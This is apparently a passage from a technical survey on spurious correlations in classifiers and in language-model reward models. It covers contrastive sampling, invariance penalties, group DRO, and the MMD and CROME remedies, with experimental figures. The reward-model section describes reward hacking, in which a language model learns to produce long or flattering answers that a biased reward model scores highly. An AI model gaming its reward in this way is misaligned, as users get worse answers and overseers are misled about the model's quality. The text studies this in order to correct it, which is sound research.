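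Chen and colleagues propose forming groups by the first model's predicted probability instead of its errors. For the digits, the combinations of colour and patch give four probabilities that the label is 1, roughly 95%, 79%, 21% and 5%. Within each of the four groups, both clues are constant, so neither helps predict the label. Their method, SCILL, uses statistical tests to find such groups, then reweights the examples so that the classes have equal proportions in each. SCILL provably removes the spurious features if the first model captures all of them. If the first model had learned only colour, there would be two groups, and the patch would still predict the label in both.

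Methods based on clusters or learning speed do not depend on a single yes-or-no guess. In the CelebA encoder that Le and colleagues examined, the clusters reflected age and beards as well as gender, so positives from other clusters can differ from the anchor in several attributes. Zhu and colleagues tested learning speed on chest X-rays in which healthy patients tended to be younger. They added a second correlation by removing 90% of the healthy men from the training data. Among patients judged healthy by the classifier trained on their representations, the judgment was correct for 59.5% of men and 34.7% of patients over 90, compared with 56.0% and 32.7% after ordinary sampling.

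## Where contrastive sampling fails

Contrastive sampling can fail even when every attribute label is correct, because the encoder learns only from the pairs it receives. Some groups have too few examples to pair, and pairs that remove one shortcut can leave another in place or remove a useful feature.

### Missing and tiny groups

Zhang and colleagues assume that the training data contain at least one example of every group. If Waterbirds had no waterbirds on land, a waterbird on water would have no positives under the CNC rule, and a landbird on land would have no negatives. The only complete comparison left would have a landbird on water as the anchor, landbirds on land as positives and waterbirds on water as negatives. An encoder can satisfy this comparison perfectly by giving one vector to waterbirds on water and another to every other image. It may then treat a waterbird on land as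 a landbird, and this error would not increase the training loss.

An invariance penalty does no better in this case. If shape reliably identifies the bird, the rule "a waterbird's shape on a water background" classifies every training image correctly in every environment, so the penalty on it is zero.

Contrastive sampling can also fail when an attribute value, such as a snowy background, is missing from all classes in the training data. Yang and colleagues consider this kind of shift harder than the others but also more common in real data. Pairs that vary only between water and land do not train the encoder to ignore snow. An invariance penalty has a better chance of finding features that also work on snow, because environments can differ in many properties of the background at once. It can still fail, because a flexible network may be invariant near its training data but not elsewhere.

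The 56 waterbirds on land are enough to form pairs, but contrastive sampling has to reuse them many times. Suppose each majority image serves once as an anchor, with one positive and one negative. The roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water draw all their positives from these 56 images, and the 3,498 landbirds on land draw all their negatives from them. Each of the 56 then appears about 19 times as a positive and 62 times as a negative per pass over the data. The encoder can lower its loss by memorizing them, for example by recognizing a particular branch, and moving their vectors next to those of the other waterbirds. This aligns the training groups but doesn't help with new images of waterbirds on land. The 56 images also can't cover all the variation in their group. A pose that occurs in 1% of waterbirds on land, for example, has a 57% chance of appearing in none of them.

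Repeating images from small groups can fail to improve worst-group accuracy, as an experiment with ordinary classifiers shows. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained on 9,000 artificial bird images, only 28 of them from the smallest group. When they copied images until each of the four groups had 6,404, each of the 28 appeared about 229 times. Worst-group accuracy was 36.6% with copying and 37.6% without.

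Early stopping and strong penalties on large parameters limit memorization, as they do for group DRO. Pasting the same birds onto new land backgrounds would produce more pairs but no new birds. Switching to an invariance penalty would not help much. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties also fall to almost zero once a network has memorized its training labels, and penalties that compare feature distributions require estimating one distribution from 56 images.

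### Class collapse

Contrastive sampling can pull examples of a class so close together that its subclasses, such as gulls and ducks among waterbirds, become indistinguishable in the representation. This is called *class collapse*. The developer may need that distinction later. For example, if the model turns out to perform badly on gulls, refitting the final layer cannot help once the encoder has stopped separating them from ducks.

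Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analyse when this happens. In their model, an animal is a dog or a cat, is fluffy or not, and may have an irrelevant feature such as a grass background. Each feature has its own direction in the input, and random noise is added. A linear encoder $f$ minimizes a simplified supervised contrastive loss,

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x'))^2\big],$$

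where $x^+$ has the same class as $x$, and $x'$ is any training example. All combinations of class, subclass and irrelevant feature are equally common.

Every encoder that minimizes this loss gives all training examples of a class the same vector, but some minimizers still separate fluffy from smooth dogs almost perfectly on new examples. They can do this because the input has far more dimensions than there are training examples. This leaves the encoder's weights unconstrained in many directions, and noise tilts some of these slightly towards fluffiness. Large weights in those directions make the encoder sensitive to fluffiness in new animals without separating any training examples. The minimizer with the smallest weights, the *minimum-norm* solution, does not have this sensitivity. If fluffiness averages zero over the data, no linear classifier on its vectors can predict fluffiness better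 than chance.

Gradient descent can learn a subclass feature before it reaches a collapsed solution. Xue and colleagues prove that it learns the feature early in training if the feature's average is far enough from zero. In simulations and in a neural network, they observed that the encoder later lost the feature. The network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, but with only 20 broader class labels. A linear classifier's accuracy on the 100 categories rose for about 200 passes over the data and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the 20 classes never fell.

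Xue and colleagues attribute the loss to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to favour simple solutions. This part is a conjecture, since they do not prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution. Their theorems cover only linear encoders and balanced data.

In this model the subclass could equally be the background, and then collapse is the intended result of contrastive sampling. The loss treats both cases the same way. CNC never uses two images of the same class as anchor and negative, so its contrastive loss does nothing to keep gulls and ducks separate.

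One remedy adds a loss that pushes individual images apart. Xue and colleagues combined the supervised loss with an *unsupervised* one, which pairs only altered copies of the same image. With 80% of the weight on the supervised part, accuracy on the 100 categories rose from 26.1% to 41.4%. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, spread images out only within their class. They point out that spread does not guarantee that similar images stay close, because swapping the positions of two images within a class leaves it unchanged. So they also trained the encoder to retain enough information to reconstruct its input. Together, the two additions raised worst-group robustness by 4.7 points over three datasets.

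The remedy partly works against the original purpose. Two copies of one image share a background that many other images lack, so training the encoder to tell images apart encourages it to represent the background again. The final layer must then learn to ignore the background.

Invariance penalties are less likely than contrastive sampling to cause class collapse. IRMv1 and V-REx constrain predictions and losses, not the distances between vectors. A class-conditional MMD penalty can be zero while gulls and ducks form separate clusters, as long as both backgrounds have the same mix of the two. However, ordinary supervised training can also merge the vectors of a class, and an invariance penalty does not prevent that.

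### Feature suppression and second shortcuts

An encoder may also never learn a feature because an easier one is enough for the training task. Xue and colleagues prove two causes of this *feature suppression* in unsupervised contrastive training.

The first cause of failure is a representation with too few dimensions. The encoder needs $K+1$ dimensions to represent all $K$ features in the data and a constant. If it has fewer, the minimum-norm solution keeps the features that vary most between examples. In one simulation with one dimension too few, the encoder lost the class feature, which had a variance of 0.64, as soon as the variance of an irrelevant feature exceeded 0.64.

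Larger representations helped in tests with real images. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to each CIFAR-100 image as an extra channel, which gave the encoder an easy but useless way to match copies. Accuracy on the 20 classes was 23.5% with the narrowest network and 57.4% with one 32 times as wide. The wider network also has more capacity throughout, so the larger representation may not explain the whole gain.

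The second cause is an *augmentation* (the random alteration of each copy) that changes the wrong feature. Suppose nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature, such as a distinctive background photograph, and the augmentation leaves it intact while slightly changing the class feature. The minimum-norm solution, however many dimensions it has, then does not encode the class feature. The remedy is to alter the irrelevant feature instead, for example by distorting colours.

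Supervised pairs reduce the problem, since a random bit no longer helps to match two different waterbirds. On the same images, the supervised loss reached 61.1% on the 20 classes, the unsupervised loss 52.3% and the combination 63.9%. But even with supervised pairs, a feature that correlates with the class can still suppress other features.

As with the patch in the digit images, CNC leaves any attribute it does not control to chance. Suppose waterbird photographs also tend to have a blue tint, and the tint matches the class in 95% of images in every group. If the classes are equally common, the tint helps as often as the background does under class-only sampling.

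Removing the background as a shortcut can even increase the benefit of using the tint. Under class-only sampling, an encoder that uses only the background has a loss of 0.25, so adding the tint can lower the loss by at most 0.25. Under the CNC rule, using the background no longer lowers the loss, and using the tint alone lowers it by 0.44, from 0.69 to 0.25. The encoder may then learn the tint as a new shortcut instead of the bird's shape, which is harder to learn.

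Matching on both attributes would solve this if there were enough images. A typical waterbird would need positives with both the unusual background and the unusual tint. If each occurs independently in 5% of waterbirds, only 0.25% have both, or about three of the roughly 1,100 waterbirds in the training set. Each further attribute this rare that the rule controls divides the expected number by 20, so a third would reduce it to 0.14.

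An invariance penalty can do better here, because nobody has to name the attributes. It still needs environments varied enough to expose both shortcuts, and it does not ensure that the network learns the shape.

### Changes within a group

In practice, the examples within a group may change as well as the proportions of groups. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, tested this by altering one group in each of three datasets:

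- **Coloured digits.** Red images of the digits 5 to 9 are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in validation and testing.
- **CelebA.** Blond men have no glasses in the training and validation images, and all of them wear glasses in the test images.
- **CivilComments.** Toxic comments that mention Black people never also mention white people in training, and always do in testing.

One of the methods, *hierarchical DRO*, extends group DRO to such changes. It allows the vector $z$ of each training example to move by a distance of up to $\epsilon_g$ in the worst possible direction. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a linear final layer with weights $w$ and offset $b$, and logistic loss, the worst case has a simple form:

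$$\max_{\lVert z'-z\rVert \le \epsilon_g} \ell(z',y) = \ln\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-y(w\cdot z+b)+\epsilon_g\lVert w\rVert\big)\Big).$$

The classifier must therefore be right by an extra margin of $\epsilon_g\lVert w\rVert$. Shen and colleagues add *bilevel* versions, which fit the final layer to the training data while adjusting the encoder and the robustness settings to lower the worst-group loss on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

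| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 62.9% | 65.5% | 40.8% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 72.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| Bilevel group DRO ($\epsilon_g = 0$) | 73.9% | 77.0% | 57.9% |
| Bilevel hierarchical DRO | 74.2% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

Group DRO still helps greatly on two of the datasets, but giving more weight to men without glasses cannot prepare a model for men with them. The worst-group guarantee no longer applies, because the loss on a group in training is a poor predictor of the loss on its changed version.

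The extra margin explains only part of the improvement. Bilevel group DRO has no such margin, yet it closes about 18 of the 24 points between group DRO and the best method on CelebA. Its encoder also learns from validation data, which already contain the rotated images in the digits dataset. The margin brought no gain on CivilComments in this comparison. The CelebA figures are also uncertain, because the test set contains only 116 blond men, so one image changes accuracy on that group by 0.9 points.

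Shen and colleagues did not test contrastive sampling or IRM. CNC would probably share group DRO's weakness, because its pairs vary gender but not glasses. In the altered CelebA data, glasses could even become a new shortcut. No blond man in the training set wears glasses, so glasses can help separate a blond male anchor from its negatives, which are men with other hair colours.

An invariance penalty would do better than contrastive sampling if the training environments already differed in this way, for example if one source contained blond men with glasses and another did not. If no environment contains them, the penalty can use no more information than contrastive sampling can.

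### Equal group sizes are not the only good target

CNC's balanced batches and ordinary resampling both aim for equal groups. Pan and colleagues asked whether such equality is necessary. In their model, the class and the attribute each produce normally distributed features. The *separability* $m_1$ measures how easily a classifier can read the class from its features, and $m_2$ does the same for the attribute. A linear classifier trained on a given mixture of groups puts relative weight $\tau$ on the attribute and has an offset $b$ in favour of one class. Its accuracy on a group with label $y=\pm1$ is

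$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\, m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the attribute matches the label and $-1$ if it does not, and $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

With four equal groups, $\tau$ and $b$ are both zero, and every group has an accuracy of 92.1% if $m_1 = m_2 = 2$. Pan and colleagues averaged accuracy over the four groups for a large grid of other mixtures, and a tenth of those mixtures reached at least 91.8%.

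This may be because, under the formula, the attribute doesn't help predict the class when it is equally common in both classes, even if one value of the attribute is much more common than the other overall. Suppose half the training images show waterbirds and 90% of the images of each class have a water background. The groups then make up 45%, 45%, 5% and 5% of the data, but the background carries no information about the bird, so the best classifier is the same as with equal groups. In this idealized model, many mixtures do as well as the balanced one on a balanced test set, though none can do better.

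Pan and colleagues trained classifiers on 343 mixtures of artificial bird images, and some mixtures did slightly better than equal groups. The best mixtures had average accuracies of 95.9% to 96.6%, compared with 95.3% for equal groups. Picking the best of 343 single runs favours lucky ones, and in repeated runs these mixtures ranged from 95.4% to 96.5%. The results suggest that groups do not need to be equal, but they are weaker evidence that making them equal does harm.

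Pan and colleagues also used the model to calculate which change in proportions would raise average accuracy fastest. The table shows the results of resampling the 9,000 bird images based on this calculation. A and B are the classes, and 1 and 2 are the attribute values.

| Training data | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,124 | 28 | 6,404 | 1,444 | 37.6% | 76.6% |
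| Copied to equal sizes | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 6,404 | 36.6% | 76.8% |
| Copied to calculated sizes | 5,799 | 857 | 6,404 | 811 | 54.1% | 82.1% |
| Reduced to equal sizes | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| Reduced to calculated sizes | 190 | 28 | 209 | 27 | 84.8% | 90.1% |

The fourth row must contain an error, because the worst group cannot do better than the average. Swapping its two figures would make the row consistent.

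The calculated sizes fit the explanation above. After copying, the two classes are almost equally common, and attribute value 1 occurs in 87% of class A and 89% of class B. About 31 copies of each image in the smallest group, instead of 229, are therefore enough to remove most of the correlation between class and attribute. Reducing the data to the same target keeps 454 images instead of 112.

The calculation also helped when Pan and colleagues added new data step by step. After 15 steps, using it gave worst-group accuracy 1.4 to 12.2 points higher than moving directly towards equal groups did, in all twelve combinations of dataset and starting point. They chose starting points where their model predicted a clear advantage, so the typical gain is probably smaller. They also warn that others could misuse the result to justify neglecting minority groups.

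This suggests that, in contrastive sampling, the classification loss could use unequal groups and repeat the rarest images less often. Pan and colleagues did not test this change, and it would not create more cross-group pairs for the contrastive loss.

An invariance penalty does not require four equal groups either. If each background is an environment, IRM needs the same class proportions on both, which the 45/45/5/5 mixture already has.

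## Paired data and invariance penalties in reward models

The reward models that developers use to train language models can also learn spurious attributes. A reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$, usually with the loss

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

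which falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

### Length and flattery as spurious attributes

If people tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring answers by their length. Bullet points and phrases that agree with the user can also serve as shortcuts. For length, the label is which answer in a pair people preferred, and the attribute is which answer is longer. The order of the answers is arbitrary, so there are only two groups, pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The second is usually the minority group.

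*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by whether the shorter answer in each pair is better. Two existing corrections for length often raised accuracy on the pairs where it is, but lowered accuracy on the others.

Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and the reward model also has a quality signal that identifies the better answer 75% of the time, whatever the lengths. When the signal favours the shorter answer, the longer one is still better with probability 57%. The model with the lowest average loss therefore always picks the longer answer, which makes it right on 80% of all pairs but wrong on every pair where the shorter answer is better.

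More data of the same kind would not remove a reward model's bias towards longer answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two causes of this bias in a related method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs. Preferred answers may be longer on average, or length may correlate with a real quality, so that the model gives length some of the weight due to that quality. Both the difference in length and the correlation are properties of the distribution, so a larger sample from it would have them too.

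In reinforcement learning, unlike in image classification, training itself can shift the mixture of answers towards cases where the reward model is wrong. For example, if long answers score well, the language model learns to write long answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### The causal reward model and its MMD penalty

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a causal reward model with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty added to the preference loss.

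1. Choose a spurious attribute and measure it in every answer.
2. Sort the answers into $M$ bins. For length they tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. For demographic terms they used 60, one for each combination of four age, three gender and five race categories.
3. Compute the MMD between every two bins and add the sum to the loss:

$$L_{\text{pref}} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

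where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. Wang and colleagues first define the penalty on the model's internal representation, but their final objective applies it to the scores. With 20 bins there are 190 different pairs of bins, and a batch of 128 preference pairs contains only about 13 answers per bin.

The *unconditional* version enforces marginal matching by comparing all answers. The *conditional* version enforces class-conditional matching by comparing preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers.

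The first experiment used an artificial form of flattery. The preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected answer did in 20%. After reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This was 92.7% with a plain reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

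The conditional version probably did better because marginal matching penalises even a correct model when class proportions differ. Here, 80% of the answers with the phrase are preferred, compared with 20% of those without it.

However, the measure is lenient. If each answer independently contained the phrase with probability 97%, all 50 would contain it for only about 22% of prompts, so the figure can be low even when flattery is frequent. The user's suggested answer was also correct in every prompt, so the experiment tests whether the penalty suppresses a phrase, not whether the language model stops endorsing errors.

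In a second experiment, the language model classified reviews as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues filtered the training data so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food. The table shows their results averaged over three concepts per dataset. Bias is how strongly the concept tends to affect the model's answer, and accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept.

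| Dataset | Measure | Plain | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| Amazon shoes | Bias | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |

The conditional penalty gave the lowest bias on all three datasets, but on IMDB the model's accuracy was close to chance. Bias may have fallen there partly because the model no longer responded much to the review.

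The methods ranked differently again in a test of discrimination, which measured how strongly age, gender and race affected decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the plain reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. When only a name suggested the person's gender, the conditional penalty did worse than the plain reward model (0.264 against 0.181).

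For length, Wang and colleagues trained 60 language models with different penalty settings and compared them with 56 that used a plain reward model, most of them with a direct deduction for length. The penalised models did better in comparisons with the starting model, and a larger $\lambda$ moved shorter answers up the ranking. The paper reports these results only as plots, and a ranking that favours shorter answers is not necessarily better.

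Because the penalty pools answers to different questions, a reward model can satisfy it and still favour longer answers. Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 0 and 1, and another has answers of 200 and 300 words with scores of −1 and 0. The average score is 0 at every length, yet the longer answer to each question scores one point higher. If lengths are normally distributed, a reward model can use the same approach to make the whole distribution of scores identical at every length. The preference loss does not prevent this, because adding a constant to all the scores for one question leaves the loss unchanged. It is unclear whether training produces such solutions. Measuring each score relative to those of other answers to the same question would rule them out.

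### How CROME builds its pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data instead. Its method, CROME, uses the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to write new pairs.

1. The language model names five qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one quality while changing as little else as possible. The better version of each pair gets the preference label.
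3. For the ties, CROME takes two answers, original or rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither is any use as a reply, so the pair gets the label "tie".
4. A plain reward model scores the new pairs, and CROME keeps those on which it is wrong or uncertain.
5. The final reward model trains on the original and the new pairs together.

For example, one pair might contain a correct explanation of why the sky is blue and a copy with an error. If the question were about baking bread instead, the same two answers would form a tie.

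With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores in a pair, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \ln\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. (The published formula has the opposite sign before the second sum, which would push tied answers apart.) A tie costs least when the two scores are equal, and its pull towards equality has strength $\tfrac12\tanh(|\Delta|/2)$.

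CROME compares chosen pairs, using a loss that depends only on differences between scores. Unlike the contrastive loss used for images, it has no anchors or negatives and does not measure distances between representations. Like contrastive sampling, it relies on choosing pairs in which the shortcut does not give the right answer.

Suppose the score is a quality term plus $c$ times the length. Under an unrelated question, the quality term is near zero for both answers, so any gap between their scores comes from length, and a tie between them pushes $c$ towards zero. This also counteracts side effects of the rewriting, for instance if the improved answers tend to be longer. But a flexible model could learn to ignore length only when an answer is irrelevant and still reward it otherwise.

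Ties under the original question would address this. Srivastava and colleagues tried one form, in which the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one in content. This method did best on reWordBench, a version of RewardBench with edits that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. Ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench itself. Both methods beat training without ties.

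Moya and colleagues show that some ties reduce reliance on the spurious attribute much more than others. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect, and some ties can increase the reliance. Selecting ties by their predicted effect, or by the size of the score gap, which takes less computation, reduced reliance about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ties.

### What CROME's benchmarks measured

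The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. The models were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and take both answers as input to predict which is better. RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs made with answers to other questions.

| Test | Plain | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
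| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

CROME improved considerably on data unlike its training set but not on similar data, as one would expect if it relied less on shortcuts specific to UltraFeedback. The gain was smaller among models that score each answer separately, with CROME reaching 85.5% on RewardBench and RRM 83.5%. In that setting, CROME scored 3.3 points below RRM on hard chat questions.

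The results do not isolate the effect of removing shortcuts. CROME beat RRM by 8.0 points on reWordBench, but it already led by 5.3 points on unedited examples. The rewritten answers also pass on some information from Gemini about what makes an answer accurate or safe, which may explain part of the large gain on safety. The edits in reWordBench also do not separate out pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

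Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 rated CROME's choice above RRM's in 45% of cases and below it in 22%, with the rest ties. On harmful prompts, increasing the number of candidates from two to 32 raised the rate of successful attacks from 32.2% to 39.4% under CROME and from 32.8% to 42.1% under the plain reward model. Even under CROME, the larger sets included more harmful answers that the reward model scored highly.

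### What each remedy needs and how it can err

The MMD penalty needs an attribute that a developer can name and measure. A word count is easy to compute, but flattery has no such measure, and the experiment above reduced it to a fixed phrase. Controlling several attributes together multiplies the number of bins. Twenty bins for length and 60 for demographic terms make 1,200 combinations, far more than a batch could fill. As with contrastive sampling, any attribute the developer leaves out can still serve as a shortcut.

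The unconditional penalty would also discourage a reward model from scoring completeness, because a complete derivation is usually longer than a fragment. The conditional penalty has the same fault if, among preferred answers, the longer ones are more complete, much as class-conditional matching discards severity in the hospital example.

A low correlation between score and length is ambiguous, because some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a linear probe to reduce the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 in a strongly biased reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.47 on another benchmark, the lowest among the methods it compared. Neither number shows how much of the correlation was due to quality.

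CROME doesn't need a list of spurious attributes, but it does need a language model that can identify what makes an answer good and change one quality without affecting the others. It also takes a lot of compute, since it generates about ten new examples for each original one before filtering. After filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size.

These rewrites can introduce the generator's biases into the data. If the generator lengthens answers when it improves them and shortens them when it makes them worse, the new preference pairs train the reward model to favour longer answers, and CROME relies on the ties to cancel this. Ties cannot correct a mistaken judgment about quality, which the reward model learns as if it were true. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites isolate qualities imperfectly. When they replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B,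 CROME's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench, but it still scored higher than RRM on both.

In an idealized model, the error provably grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. But the proof assumes that changing a real quality never changes a spurious attribute, so it does not cover rewrites that make an answer both clearer and longer.

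A developer who knows the misleading cue can build pairs more directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps the preferred answer unchanged and uses GPT-4o to add the cue to the rejected answer while preserving its substance. This adds examples to the minority group, in which the worse answer contains the cue.

### Tests of both remedies in 2026

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a shared test. Its method, CausalRM, splits the representation into a part that determines the score and a part that should carry no information about preference. The paper compares CausalRM with the MMD penalty and with GoalRM, which trains its representations with a contrastive objective.

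In the first test, on mathematics, the MMD penalty targeted length. In the second, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" preceded 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers in training, but was equally common in both at test time. The table gives accuracy on held-out data from the training source, then on other datasets.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.9%, 83.0% | 59.2%, 53.9% |
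| GoalRM | 68.3%, 82.2% | 62.2%, 56.9% |
| MMD penalty | 69.3%, 83.6% | 67.1%, 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1%, 85.6% | 70.6%, 61.2% |

The MMD penalty helped much more against the artificial phrase than against length. In the mathematics data, the baseline reward models gave longer answers lower scores, so a fixed deduction for each word would have made the bias worse. The MMD penalty works against a bias in either direction. GoalRM does not choose its comparisons by the artificial phrase, so its weaker result is not evidence against contrastive sampling.

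None of the reward models in this comparison were trained on constructed pairs like CROME's. The CROME experiments don't include an MMD penalty, and Moya and colleagues compare their selected ties only with randomly chosen ones. No work from 2026 appears to have tested an MMD penalty and CROME-style pairs on the same benchmark.
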